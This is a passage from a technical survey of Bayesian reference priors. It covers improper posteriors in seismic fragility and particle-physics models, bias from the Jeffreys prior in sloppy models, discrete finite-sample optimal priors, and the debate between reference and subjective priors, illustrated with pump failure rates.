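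In 2008, Daniel Straub and Armen Der Kiureghian proposed a widely cited prior that combines a normal distribution for $\log\theta_1$ with $1/\theta_2$ for $\theta_2$. Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2023), in *Reference prior for Bayesian estimation of seismic fragility curves*, show that this prior gives an improper posterior for every data set, because the likelihood approaches a positive constant as $\theta_2$ increases and the integral of $1/\theta_2$ over large $\theta_2$ is infinite.

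Van Biesbroeck and colleagues used the multivariate Jeffreys prior rather than the sequential procedure, so they did not designate a quantity of interest. The Fisher information for one test is averaged over the intensities the tests might use. To estimate the distribution of intensities, they generated 100,000 artificial earthquake signals from 97 real recordings. Computing the prior at one point takes several numerical integrals, and a Markov chain evaluates the prior at every step, so they computed a table of its values once at $500\times500$ points and interpolated between them. The table depends on the earthquakes expected at the site but not on the component, so the same table can be used for every component in a plant.

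They tested the prior on simulations of a simple oscillator and of a piping system from a French reactor. For each system and each sample size they tried, between 15 and 100 tests, they drew 200 samples. They compared the estimated curves with the curve fitted to all the simulations (100,000 for the oscillator and 10,000 for the pipes). With 20 or 30 tests, maximum likelihood often gave $\theta_2=0$, a curve that jumps from no failures to certain failure at a single intensity. The prior with $1/\theta_2$ produced many extreme parameter values and wider intervals than the Jeffreys prior. Since its posterior is improper, the sampled parameter values have no distribution to converge to, and the extreme values would become more extreme in a longer run.

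The Jeffreys prior can still give an improper posterior when the sample is small. According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, the posterior is proper, but an appendix lists exceptions. One is the case from the previous section, in which every failure occurred at a higher intensity than every survival. For the same reason, the posterior is improper if no component failed or if all of them failed. In the simulations, 10% of the earthquakes caused a failure, so 20 random tests contain no failures with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%.

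Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2025), in *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves*, address this by multiplying the Jeffreys prior by $\theta_2^\gamma$, using the constrained version of the criterion described in an earlier section. They also replace the table with a formula that has the same tails:

$$\pi(\theta_1,\theta_2)\;\propto\;\frac{\theta_2^{\gamma}}{\theta_1\,(\theta_2+\theta_2^3)}\,\exp\left\{-\frac{(\log\theta_1-m)^2}{2(v+\theta_2^2)}\right\} .$$

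Here $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the log intensity. They report that the formula gave results indistinguishable from those of the computationally intensive calculation.

The posterior is proper for every data set only when $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. They state a range of 0 to 2 because they check the tail in $\theta_2$ while holding $\theta_1$ fixed. The exponential factor spreads over more values of $\theta_1$ as $\theta_2$ grows, so integrating over $\theta_1$ multiplies the tail by about $\theta_2$. The tail then behaves like $\theta_2^{\gamma-2}$, whose integral is infinite when $\gamma$ is 1 or more. The data cannot correct this, because the likelihood stays positive when $\log\theta_1$ grows in proportion to $\theta_2$. Their simulations with $\gamma$ up to 1.9 showed almost no difference in results, another case in which a Markov chain gave no sign that the posterior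 was improper.

The 2025 paper also uses the expected information for its original purpose, the design of experiments. After each test, the method chooses the intensity whose result is expected to change the posterior most, as measured by an $\alpha$-divergence. The chosen intensities fall into two groups, one below $\theta_1$ and one above. The method needs a proper prior because it averages over the current posterior, even when the first few tests include no failures.

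They tried this on 80,000 simulations of the piping system. With spectral acceleration as the measure of intensity, the squared error of the posterior median curve after about 100 tests was close to that of the probit curve fitted by maximum likelihood to all 80,000 simulations. With randomly drawn earthquakes, the error was still almost ten times as large after 250 tests. A simple stopping rule ended testing after about 60 tests with spectral acceleration and about 40 with peak ground acceleration. The prior still assumes that the earthquakes are drawn at random. A strict reference analysis would derive the prior from the design used, which is hard when each test depends on the results so far.

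### Signal and background in particle physics

A particle detector counts $N$ events, some from the process under study and others from background processes that look the same. Demortier and colleagues model $N$ as a Poisson variable with mean $\varepsilon s+b$. The quantity of interest is the cross section $s$, which measures how often the process occurs. The expected background is $b$, and $\varepsilon$ combines the amount of collision data with the detector's efficiency. Physicists usually have good information about $\varepsilon$ and $b$ from other measurements but little about $s$, for which they conventionally used a flat prior.

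Physicists often combined the flat prior with a normal distribution for $\varepsilon$, cut off at zero, which gives an improper posterior. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the integral of the likelihood over $s$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. The cut-off normal density is positive at $\varepsilon=0$, so integrating $1/\varepsilon$ against it gives infinity. A very small $\varepsilon$ is compatible with a very large $s$, and the flat prior does not give such values of $s$ less weight.

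Suppose the detector records no events and $\varepsilon$ has mean 1. If $\varepsilon$ were known exactly, the 95% upper limit for $s$ would be 3.0. The table shows the limit when the computer cuts off the flat prior at some maximum value of $s$.

| Flat prior cut off at | $\varepsilon$ uncertain by 20% | $\varepsilon$ uncertain by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 424 |

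With an uncertainty of 50%, the limit grows almost in proportion to the cutoff. With 20%, the density at $\varepsilon=0$ is so small that the divergence does not appear at any practical cutoff, although the exact posterior is also improper. Demortier and colleagues warn that numerical truncation often hides the problem in this way.

For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $b$, the Jeffreys rule gives

$$\pi(s\mid\varepsilon,b)\;\propto\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\varepsilon s+b}} .$$

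The factor $\varepsilon$ in the numerator cancels the $1/\varepsilon$ that made the flat prior fail. Because this prior has infinite mass, the factor depends on the bounded ranges used to scale it. If $s$ runs from 0 to the same upper bound for every $\varepsilon$, the factor is $\sqrt\varepsilon$ instead, and Demortier and colleagues show that some reasonable priors for $\varepsilon$ still make the posterior improper. They get the correct factor by instead bounding the expected number of signal events, $\varepsilon s$. They took this solution from Berger and Sun, and note that the theory offers no general guidance on the choice.

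### Using the evidence about the background

Demortier and colleagues use gamma priors for $\varepsilon$ and $b$ rather than reference priors, because information about both is available. If a separate measurement with an expected count of $cb$, where $c$ is known, records $y$ background events, the reference posterior for $b$ is a gamma distribution with shape $y+\tfrac12$ and rate $c$. This posterior becomes the prior for $b$ in the main analysis. If the information comes from simulation or theory, they match the mean and standard deviation of the gamma distribution to the estimate and its uncertainty.

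An analyst can combine these informative priors with a reference prior for $s$ in two ways. The first is to derive the reference prior for $s$ at fixed $\varepsilon$ and $b$, as above, and multiply it by the priors for $\varepsilon$ and $b$. The formula for the reference prior then stays the same when the information about $\varepsilon$ or $b$ changes. The second is to average the likelihood over $\varepsilon$ and $b$ and then apply the Jeffreys rule to the resulting model for $s$ alone. This needs no bounded ranges, but it requires a prior for $\varepsilon$ and $b$ given $s$, and the analyst must recompute the prior for $s$ whenever the information about $\varepsilon$ or $b$ changes. Demortier and colleagues recommend doing both when in doubt, to check robustness. With 20% uncertainty on $\varepsilon$ and $b$, the two posteriors were almost the same.

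To show how the priors differ, the table compares their 95% upper limits for $s$ when the detector records no events, assuming $\varepsilon=1$ and a known background.

| Expected background | Flat prior | Reference prior | Classical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

When no events are observed, the classical limit falls as the expected background rises, and it would be negative for a background above 3. This is strange to a Bayesian, because the likelihood is $e^{-s}$ times $e^{-b}$, so the data give the same information about the signal whatever the background. The flat prior gives a limit that does not depend on the background, but the reference prior contains $b$, so its limit rises with the background and then levels off.

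Demortier and colleagues checked the coverage of 95% upper limits and 68% central intervals by fixing $s$ at its true value and averaging over the priors for $\varepsilon$ and $b$. The coverage converged to the stated probabilities as they increased the number of repeated measurements, but it can be poor for a single small count. With no background and a true $s$ of 2, a count of zero gives a reference limit of 1.9, which is below the true value. This happens in 13.5% of experiments, so the coverage is 86.5%. The flat prior's coverage never falls below 95% in this case, so a physicist who wants coverage of at least 95% has a reason to keep the flat prior when $\varepsilon$ is well known.

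The last test used data from the D0 experiment at Fermilab on single top quark production, with about 500 events spread over 50 bins. A program drew values of $s$, $\varepsilon$ and $b$ from the posterior under a flat prior and reweighted each draw by the Jeffreys prior, which it estimated by simulating data at those values. The resulting posterior was close to the flat-prior posterior, so the choice between these priors made little difference with this many events. The flat-prior posterior was also proper here, because a very large $s$ would require a tiny $\varepsilon$ in every bin.

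### Which part of the work was hard

Jeffreys' rule gave the basic form of the prior in all three fields, so deriving it was relatively easy. The difficulties arose where the likelihood levels off, and more data can remove only some of them.

| Model | Where the likelihood levels off | Does more data make a flat or vague prior safe? | Hardest part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial data, rough surface | Very short and very long correlation lengths | No | Inverting large matrices and proving that the posterior is proper |
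| Fragility curve | Very gradual curves, and very steep ones if failures and survivals separate | Only for the steep curves | Samples too small or too tidy to rule out a steep curve |
| Signal and background | Tiny $\varepsilon$ together with enormous $s$ | A second bin does, but more events in one bin do not | Choosing the bounded ranges and including the evidence about $\varepsilon$ and $b$ |

A spatial analyst has to compute a new prior for each set of sites, while the engineers can reuse one table for a whole plant and the physicists have a formula for any single count.

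## Models with many parameters and little data

The models in the previous section had two or three unknowns, but a model of the chemistry inside a cell can have hundreds of rate constants. Experiments determine only a few combinations of them. Analysts derive a reference prior by imagining the experiment repeated endlessly, which would eventually reveal every constant. When no feasible experiment could do that, a prior based on this imagined limit can distort conclusions from the real data.

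### Parameters measured in standard errors

The Fisher information gives a natural unit of length for a parameter. With $n$ observations, a small step $d\theta$ is $\sqrt{n\,I(\theta)}\,d\theta$ standard errors long, and the length of the whole range is

$$L=\int\sqrt{n\,I(\theta)}\,d\theta .$$

The range of a coin's success rate is $\pi\sqrt n$ standard errors long, or about 10 for ten tosses, so ten tosses can distinguish roughly ten success rates. If a parameter's whole range is shorter than one standard error, moving the parameter from one end to the other barely changes the distribution of the data. Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, call such a parameter irrelevant.

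In models with many parameters, the long and short directions are usually combinations of parameters. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, review models from physics, biology and engineering in which a few directions are long and the rest get shorter and shorter, spaced roughly evenly on a log scale. Physicists call these models sloppy. Abbott and Machta say it is common for a direction to be $10^{-10}$ times as important as the most relevant one. Repeating an experiment $M$ times lengthens every direction by a factor of only $\sqrt M$, so it would take $10^{20}$ repetitions to make such a direction as long as the most relevant one was at the start. The Jeffreys prior does not distinguish long directions from short ones, because $M$ only multiplies it by a constant, which cancels when the prior is normalized.

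### How irrelevant parameters bias relevant ones

With several parameters, the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix measures volume in standard errors. The multivariate Jeffreys prior spreads its mass evenly over this volume, including thickness that the data cannot resolve. Abbott and Machta show the effect with a shape that tapers like a cone. A relevant parameter $\theta$ runs from 0 to 50 standard errors. Each of 25 irrelevant parameters has a range $\theta/50$ standard errors wide, so none is ever wider than one. The volume at a given $\theta$ is proportional to the product of the 25 widths, which gives

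$$\pi(\theta)\;\propto\;\theta^{25}.$$

The prior probability that $\theta$ lies in the lower half of its range is then $2^{-26}$, or one in 67 million, although the experiment cannot detect the taper. If the reading is 10, the posterior mean is about 12.1, two standard errors too high. For large readings the shift is approximately the number of irrelevant parameters divided by the reading, so adding unmeasurable detail to the model increases the error. A hundred times as much data would cut the shift to at most a quarter of the new standard error.

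If the analyst names $\theta$ as the quantity of interest, the sequential procedure removes the factor $\theta^{25}$ and leaves a flat prior. The cone, like Stein's example, is therefore evidence against the multivariate Jeffreys prior but not against reference priors in general. But in a sloppy model the relevant quantity may be an unfamiliar combination of dozens of parameters, and the analyst may not know which combination to name.

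### Twenty-six decay rates

Quinn and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mixture of $D$ substances, present in equal amounts, that decay at unknown rates $k_1,\dots,k_D$. The signal at time $t$ is

$$y_t=\frac1D\sum_{\mu=1}^{D}e^{-k_\mu t}.$$

The data are 26 measurements between times 1 and 5, each with a normal error of standard deviation 0.1. With 3 rates in the model, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit, but with 26 rates and the same data, the centre of the posterior was more than 20 standard deviations from the best-fitting curve. This distance combines all the measurements, so the typical difference at a single time is about $20/\sqrt{26}$, or 3.9 standard deviations, which is 0.39 on a signal that starts at 1.

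A formula that Abbott and Machta give for a slightly different design explains the size of the error. Suppose there are as many measurements as rates, at times $1,2,\dots,D$, and let $\varphi_\mu=e^{-k_\mu}$ be the fraction of substance $\mu$ that survives one unit of time. The Jeffreys prior is then

$$\pi(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_D)\;\propto\;\prod_{\mu<\nu}|\varphi_\mu-\varphi_\nu| .$$

With 26 substances the product has 325 factors, one for each pair, and each factor is zero when the pair's two rates are equal. The prior therefore favors fractions spread across the range from 0 to 1 in a nearly fixed pattern. The signal at time 1 is the average of these fractions, and its prior has mean 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.013, far below the measurement error of 0.1. If all the substances decayed slowly and the true signal were 0.9, it would lie about 30 prior standard deviations from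 the mean.

The reference prior for the signal at time 1 is flat between 0 and 1, so choosing that signal as the quantity of interest removes this particular bias. It does not prevent bias in the signal at the other 25 times. Abbott and Machta compared the Jeffreys prior with a log-normal prior on each rate, a common choice for positive parameters, but not with a sequential reference prior. The log-normal prior did better than the Jeffreys prior when there were many rates, though its performance also worsened as the number of rates grew.

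The smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix in the 26-rate example is about $10^{-50}$, so it would take about $10^{50}$ repetitions for every parameter direction to be at least one standard error long. Even at one repetition per second, this would take far longer than the age of the universe, which is about $4\times10^{17}$ seconds. Predictions of the signal could become accurate much sooner, as the estimate of $\theta$ does in the cone, but the argument that justifies the Jeffreys prior in the limit of infinitely many repetitions does not apply here.

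### Maximising the information from the actual data

Mattingly, Transtrum, Abbott and Machta propose a different prior in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*. They keep Bernardo's criterion, the expected information, but calculate it for the number of observations the experiment will actually produce.

As in the example of one coin toss, the best prior consists of separate points, because it has mass only where the average gain $g(\theta)$ is largest. With finite data, $g$ is a very smooth (analytic) function, so unless it is constant, it reaches its maximum at only finitely many points of a bounded range. However, if the model has an exact continuous symmetry, such as an unknown angle on a circle, the best prior is constant.

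Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Binomial Channel*, prove that the best prior for a coin is unique and symmetric about $1/2$, and that it always gives weight to 0 and 1. They also work out the exact priors for up to three tosses.

| Tosses | Points | Probabilities | Expected information in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 15/34, 4/34, 15/34 | 0.754 |
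| 3 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 15/38, 8/38, 15/38 | 0.865 |

In a model with several parameters, the edges of the parameter space often correspond to simpler models, and Mattingly and colleagues found that the best prior favours them. They studied the decay model with two rates and two measurement times. When the measurements are very noisy, the prior has only two points, one where both rates are zero and nothing decays, and one where both are infinite and everything has already decayed. With less noise, points appear along the edge where the two rates are equal, which is a model with a single rate. Points fill the interior only when the noise is lower still. Going from one relevant parameter to two takes roughly 50 times as much data. The experiment's design determines this selection before any data arrive, whereas the usual methods of model selection compare models after fitting them.

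The prior can favor several simpler models rather than a single familiar one. For an enzyme reaction with three rate constants, Abbott and Machta found that the prior concentrates on two edges, which include the Michaelis-Menten approximation that biochemists already use. For a reaction with eight rate constants, it has mass on at least five different one-parameter edges, and none describes the reaction well by itself.

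They score a prior by its bias pressure, which is $g(\theta)$ minus the expected information and is positive where the prior has too little mass. The highest bias pressure for the Jeffreys prior was about 14 bits for the first enzyme model, 28 for the second, and over 500 for the model with 26 decay rates. In that last model, the Jeffreys prior also captured less than one bit of expected information, while the best prior captured about the same amount with any number of rates above three. A positive score does not by itself indicate a problem. For a long run of coin tosses, the Jeffreys prior has a bias pressure of about 1.2 bits at $\theta=0$, and more tosses do not remove it.

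The best prior is also bound to score better on these measures, because it maximises the expected information. The distance between the posterior and the best fit is more independent evidence. Abbott and Machta simulated 100 data sets with 11 decay rates and found much smaller distances under the best prior than under the Jeffreys prior. But they drew the data sets from the distribution that the best prior predicts, which favours that prior. The 20-standard-deviation miss is stronger evidence.

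### How the number of points grows

Suppose an unknown mean lies between $-1$ and 1, and each reading has a normal error of standard deviation 1. Averaging $M$ readings is equivalent to taking one reading, with the same error, of a mean whose range is $\sqrt M$ times as wide. Liu, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Support Transitions of the Amplitude-Constrained Gaussian Channel*, find the widths at which the best prior gains a point. This table converts those widths to numbers of readings.

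| Readings | Best prior |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $-1$ and 1 |
| 3 to 8 | $-1$, 0 and 1 |
| 9 to 16 | $-1$, 1 and a pair on either side of 0 |
| 17, and somewhat beyond | The same four kinds of point, with 0 added |

With 9 readings, the inner pair is at $\pm0.13$. *On the Evolution of the Capacity-Achieving Input Support* (2026) proves that the number of points changes only at the centre, and by at most one at a time. Existing points move continuously as the range widens.

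How fast the number of points grows for long ranges is still an open question. Mattingly and colleagues found numerically that it grows like $L^{4/3}$, where $L$ is the length of the range in standard errors. Abbott and Machta gave a heuristic derivation in *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems*. Equally spaced points $a$ standard errors apart lose about $e^{-(2\pi/a)^2}$ nats compared with a continuous prior. The points stay well apart near the ends of the range, and varying the spacing also loses information. Balancing the two losses, they found that the density of points grows like the cube root of the distance from the end, which gives a total of order $L^{4/3}$.

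*An Improved Lower Bound on Cardinality of Support* (Wang, Barletta and Dytso, 2025) proves that for a normal mean the number of points grows at least as fast as $L\sqrt{\log L}$. This bound improves on the older linear one only when the range is longer than about 600,000 standard errors, so its interest is theoretical. The best proven upper bound is of order $L^2$, so $L^{4/3}$ is possible but unproved. For $n$ coin tosses, $L^{4/3}$ would mean $n^{2/3}$ points. Favano and colleagues prove an upper limit of $2+n/2$ and cite a conjecture, based on numerical results, of $n^{3/4}$.

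Rounding errors make such numerical estimates unreliable. The loss formula gives $5\times10^{-5}$ nats for points two standard errors apart, but $7\times10^{-18}$ for points one standard error apart, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect. Barletta and Dytso (2026) argue in *Support Size of ε-Capacity-Achieving Inputs for the Amplitude-Constrained AWGN Channel* that the growth laws conflict because the programs used different tolerances. If the prior's allowed shortfall from the maximum shrinks like a power of $1/L$ with an exponent of at least one, it needs on the order of $L\sqrt{\log L}$ points.

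### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the prior depends on the sample size, so the posterior from earlier data cannot serve as the prior for later data. Suppose a coin lands heads three times. An analyst who planned two tosses, used the prior for two tosses and then updated on the third gives probability $30/31$, or 0.968, to a coin that always lands heads, while an analyst who planned three tosses gives it $15/16$, or 0.938.

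Mattingly and colleagues reply that the Jeffreys prior has the same defect whenever a second experiment differs from the first, because the combined experiment needs a new prior. They count further repetitions as a different experiment, since a million repetitions are equivalent to a much better instrument. The reply is fair against anyone who accepts reference priors, because these already depend on the stopping rule. But an analyst using the Jeffreys prior can collect more data of the same kind without changing the prior, whereas one using the finite-sample prior must know how much data will arrive before choosing it.

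Another objection is that a prior on separate points gives no mass to the values between them, so it almost certainly excludes the true value. Quinn and colleagues reply that an analyst who collects enough data to notice the gaps should have used the prior for the larger sample, which has more points. They also argue that using separate points along a relevant direction is no worse than rounding a measurement to a sensible number of digits, and that fixing a parameter at an extreme value along an irrelevant direction is ordinary scientific practice. For example, quantum electrodynamics sets the strength of every force except electromagnetism to zero, which is false, but it still predicts very accurately.

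These replies work better for predictions than for statements about the parameter. After one head and one tail, the prior for two tosses leaves the analyst certain that the success rate is exactly $1/2$. The interval is then a single value, so its coverage is zero for almost every true rate. Beta(1/2, 1/2) is much better for estimating the rate with a realistic margin of error.

The third objection is the amount of computation required. The points interact through the data they predict, so the program has to adjust them all together. Early calculations covered at most two parameters. Abbott and Machta reached 26 by replacing the expected information with an approximation that needs only the distances between the predictions of different points. They also tried the lower bound of Nalisnick and Smyth, but for every model in their paper it gave a two-point prior at every noise level. An exact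 solution is often unnecessary. According to calculations by Liu and colleagues, with 9 readings of the normal mean the best three-point prior yields 1.2710 bits and the optimal four-point prior 1.2715.

### A cheaper prior, and neural networks

Quinn and colleagues propose an approximation that is easier to sample:

1. For each possible data set, find the highest likelihood that any parameter value gives it.
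2. Draw data sets with probability proportional to this highest likelihood.
3. For each draw, record the best-fitting parameter value. The recorded values are a sample from the prior.

When a normal mean is restricted to a range $L$ standard errors wide, every reading outside the range has its best fit at the nearer end. Each end therefore gets probability $0.5/(1+L/\sqrt{2\pi})$, and the rest is spread evenly between them. Each end gets 36% when $L=1$, 10% when $L=10$ and 1.2% when $L=100$. The prior leaves no gaps between points, and in the decay models with many rates it captured nearly as much information as the best prior. It still depends on the sample size.

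*Deep Reference Priors* (2022) applied the finite-sample idea to neural networks that classify images, whose weights are the parameters. For very small samples, the prior puts more mass on networks of low complexity. One application computed the prior from unlabelled images, so that the network could learn from a few labelled examples per class. Another computed it from labelled data for a related task, to pretrain the network while letting data from the new task affect the posterior as much as possible. The paper presented this as the first use of reference priors for medium-sized deep networks. More recent theoretical work has returned to small models, such as the coin and the normal mean, for which Favano, Liu and their colleagues proved exact results in 2026.

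## Choosing between reference, subjective and informative priors

An analyst derives a reference prior without using anything known about the parameter's value. This is useful when little is known or when colleagues disagree, but it leaves out relevant evidence when, for example, the analyst is estimating the failure rate of a new pump whose predecessors have run for years with hardly a failure. Anyone choosing a prior therefore has to decide how much outside knowledge to use and in what form.

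### Five kinds of prior

A subjective prior represents what a particular person believes. An engineer might work one out by considering the odds at which they would bet on various failure rates. Its main advantage is coherence, since the same distribution can be used to answer every question about the parameters and to guide any decision that depends on them.

An informative prior adds substantial knowledge from outside the data, such as the results of earlier studies. Many subjective priors are informative, but an informative prior can also be based on records that anyone can inspect. Informative priors help most when new data are scarce.

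A weakly informative prior is proper and deliberately includes less information than the analyst has. It gives low probability to absurd values, such as a failure rate above one half for a commercial pump, and otherwise lets the data determine the result. Bernardo accepts such priors as approximations to a genuine prior that would take too much work to specify.

A vague proper prior is a distribution so wide that the analyst hopes it will have no influence, such as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000. It works with software that accepts only proper priors and guarantees a proper posterior.

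The model and the quantity of interest determine a reference prior, so two analysts who agree on these get the same posterior from the same data. The resulting credible intervals usually have close to their nominal coverage, even in small samples.

### A failure rate after 20 trials and after 2,000

Suppose an engineer tests 20 pumps and none fails. The quantity of interest is the long-run failure rate $\theta$. With a Beta$(a,b)$ prior and $r$ failures in $n$ trials, the posterior mean is

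$$\frac{a+r}{a+b+n}=\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}+\frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac rn ,$$

a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed rate. The prior counts as much as $a+b$ trials. The table compares four priors. The informative one, Beta(1, 99), is worth 100 earlier trials with one failure. The weakly informative one, Beta(1, 9), gives a failure rate above one half a probability of only 0.002.

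| Prior | Worth in trials | 0 failures in 20: mean | 95% upper limit | 20 failures in 2,000: mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.045 | 0.133 | 0.0105 | 0.0145 |
| Reference, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 0.0102 | 0.0142 |
| Weakly informative, Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 0.033 | 0.098 | 0.0104 | 0.0144 |
| Informative, Beta(1, 99) | 100 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.0100 | 0.0138 |

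The informative prior counts as 100 trials, so it accounts for 83% of the weight in its posterior after 20 observed trials and 5% after 2,000. A buyer who wants 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.05 would accept the pumps after 20 trials only under the informative prior, but after 2,000 trials would accept them under all four priors.

The weight of a prior does not fully describe its influence. The flat prior is worth only one trial more than the reference prior, yet after 20 trials its posterior mean is almost twice as large, because both priors have a mean of one half, far from the data. A better measure is how far the prior moves the posterior mean from the observed rate $f$, in posterior standard deviations. For a prior with weight $w$ and mean $m$, and much more data than $w$, the shift is approximately

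$$\frac{w\,|m-f|}{\sqrt{n f(1-f)}} .$$

With 20 failures in 2,000 trials, the flat prior shifts the posterior mean 0.22 standard deviations from the observed failure rate, and the reference prior shifts it 0.11. Four times as much data would halve both shifts. Once the shift is around a tenth of a standard deviation, few decisions can depend on it.

Another measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the analyst's posterior and the reference posterior. For the informative prior it is 0.34 nats after 20 trials and about 0.006 after 2,000.

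The informative prior agrees so well with the others at 2,000 trials partly because its mean failure rate, 1%, matched the rate in the trials. If 100 of the 2,000 pumps had failed, the posterior means would be 0.050 under the reference prior and 0.048 under the informative one, still 0.4 standard deviations apart. A small sample that contradicts the prior is more dangerous. With 5 failures in 20 trials, the informative prior gives a mean of 0.05 and the reference prior 0.26. Before trusting the lower figure, the engineer should calculate the probability of such data under the informative prior. Five or more failures had a probability of less than one in 10,000, so the earlier trials probably came from a different kind of pump.

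### The case for subjective priors

Lindley, whose measure of information underlies the reference prior, set out the subjective objections to it in a comment published with Bernardo's 1997 dialogue. He mainly objected that a default prior comes from the model, when it should come from what people knew before they saw the data. Suppose two statisticians have the same knowledge about a parameter but collect different kinds of data. Their reference priors differ because their models differ. The reference prior's dependence on the stopping rule is one example.

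Lindley repeats Bruno de Finetti's warning against treating a parameter as a mere Greek letter. The default prior for a success rate is the same whether the trials are births or coin tosses, although people already know a great deal about both. Lindley also rejects the idea that data can speak for themselves, because how much people learn from data depends on what they already know. For example, a visitor can learn a lot from a map showing the way to John's house, but John learns almost nothing from it.

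He also objects to improper priors: "No one has ever held an opinion about something that is improper." He argues that default priors work against the way science accumulates results. Scientists reach firm conclusions by repeating experiments and bringing earlier results to each new one, but an analyst who starts every analysis from a default prior ignores those results.

Philip Dawid objected to the loss of coherence. Reference priors depend on the quantity of interest, so their posteriors don't obey the ordinary rules of probability when combined. His example is Stein's problem of many normal means. For the 1,000 means of the earlier section, with an average squared reading of 2, the reference posterior for the average square of the means gives a probability of practically one that this average is below 2. The flat prior, which is the reference prior for each single mean, gives practically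 zero. Dawid then imagines bending the boundary of the region slightly, so that it no longer depends on the sum of squares alone, and asks whether the probability should suddenly jump. He concluded that no theory with non-subjective priors "can truly be called Bayesian", although he saw good practical reasons for default priors and expected them to stay.

### The replies

Bernardo replies to Dawid by repeating that reference priors do not describe beliefs. He accepts that a person making a decision should try to use a single prior that reflects their own knowledge. That person can still compare their prior with the reference priors for several quantities to find out what it implies about each quantity.

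Bernardo argues on practical grounds that a joint prior for many parameters is difficult to work out, and that a convenient prior chosen instead may overwhelm the data in some direction the analyst never examined. He recommends the reference prior as an "insurance policy" against this. Lindley also calls assessing a joint prior a formidable task and accepts reference priors as a sensible substitute until better methods exist, although he would rather fund research into those methods.

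The argument from difficulty is weak for the pumps, where there is one parameter with a plain meaning and a record of earlier trials. The engineer can answer Lindley's point about repeated experiments and keep the reference prior by treating the earlier trials as data. If one of 100 earlier pumps failed, and the new 20 are of the same kind, the reference posterior from all 120 trials is Beta(1.5, 119.5), with mean 0.012. This uses all the evidence and lets the reader see which part is old.

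Pooling requires the old and new trials to be comparable. In his reply to Lindley, Bernardo doubts that the posterior from the last experiment should always become the prior for the next, because too much may have changed in between. He also points out that intervals from reference posteriors have good coverage over repeated experiments, which subjective priors cannot guarantee.

The case for a common standard is strongest when readers don't know the analyst. Bernardo observes that scientists rarely run a study unless they expect it to add substantially to what is known, so a prior that the data dominate suits most published research. A reader with a different opinion can combine it with the reported likelihood.

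David Cox, who was not a Bayesian, questioned the premise that both camps share. The axioms meant to show that everyone must have a prior assume that all probabilities are comparable, and Cox thought that real uncertainties may be of different kinds. He found it reassuring when several approaches gave similar answers, and instructive to find out why when they did not.

### Why a vague proper prior can be worse than an improper one

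Many analysts choose a very wide proper prior instead of working out one that reflects what they know or deriving a reference prior. Berger and colleagues call it a common misperception that this is safer than using a constant prior. The posterior can depend on how wide the analyst happened to make the prior, as it can when estimating the variance among several means.

The same thing can happen with the pumps. Analysts often describe a failure rate by its log odds, $\log[\theta/(1-\theta)]$, and give the log odds a wide normal prior centred on zero. After 0 failures in 20 trials, the results are:

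| Standard deviation of the prior on the log odds | Posterior mean failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

Each tenfold increase in the prior's standard deviation lowers the estimated failure rate about tenfold. With no failures in the data, the likelihood is almost constant for all very negative log odds, and a wider prior puts more of its mass there. A constant prior on the log odds is Haldane's prior, whose posterior is improper for these data. Wide proper priors still give proper posteriors, so the problem is easy to miss, and an analyst who tried only a standard deviation of 100 would report a failure rate of 0.0004 from 20 trials.

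Berger and colleagues argue that with the constant prior, analysts can at least notice an improper posterior, because a Markov chain run on it will usually fail to converge. The seismic fragility calculations showed that this is optimistic.

The mathematical argument against vague proper priors is stronger than the one from simulation. An analyst who uses an improper prior can check whether the posterior is proper, and an improper posterior exposes the problem. With a vague proper prior the posterior is always proper, so the analyst can find the problem only by repeating the analysis with several prior widths, which is laborious when a model has many vague priors. If software requires a proper prior, Bernardo recommends a proper approximation to the reference prior.

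### Using part of what is known

The definition of a reference prior leaves room for partial knowledge, because the analyst can narrow the class of candidate priors to those that agree with the known facts. Suppose the facts are expected values, so that the prior must satisfy $\int g_i(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta=\beta_i$ for some functions $g_i$. If a restricted reference prior exists, Bernardo shows that it has the form

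$$\pi(\theta\mid\text{facts})\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,\exp\Big\{\sum_i\lambda_i\,g_i(\theta)\Big\},$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the ordinary reference prior and the constants $\lambda_i$ make the expected values come out right.

For a location parameter $\mu$ the ordinary reference prior is constant. If the prior mean must be $\mu_0$ and the prior variance $\sigma_0^2$, the formula gives the exponential of a quadratic in $\mu$. The two conditions then fix the constants, and the result is

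$$\pi(\mu)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{-\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}\right\},$$

a normal distribution. This is a good argument for the common habit of using normal priors when only a mean and a spread are known. Suppose earlier work puts a length at 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a new reading with a normal error of standard deviation 1 gives 13. The posterior is normal with mean 12.4 and standard deviation 0.89.

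A restricted reference prior exists only if the known facts constrain the prior enough. If only the mean of $\mu$ is known, the formula gives $e^{\lambda\mu}$, which has infinite mass on the whole line, so no restricted reference prior exists. Requiring only that the prior be proper is usually not enough either.

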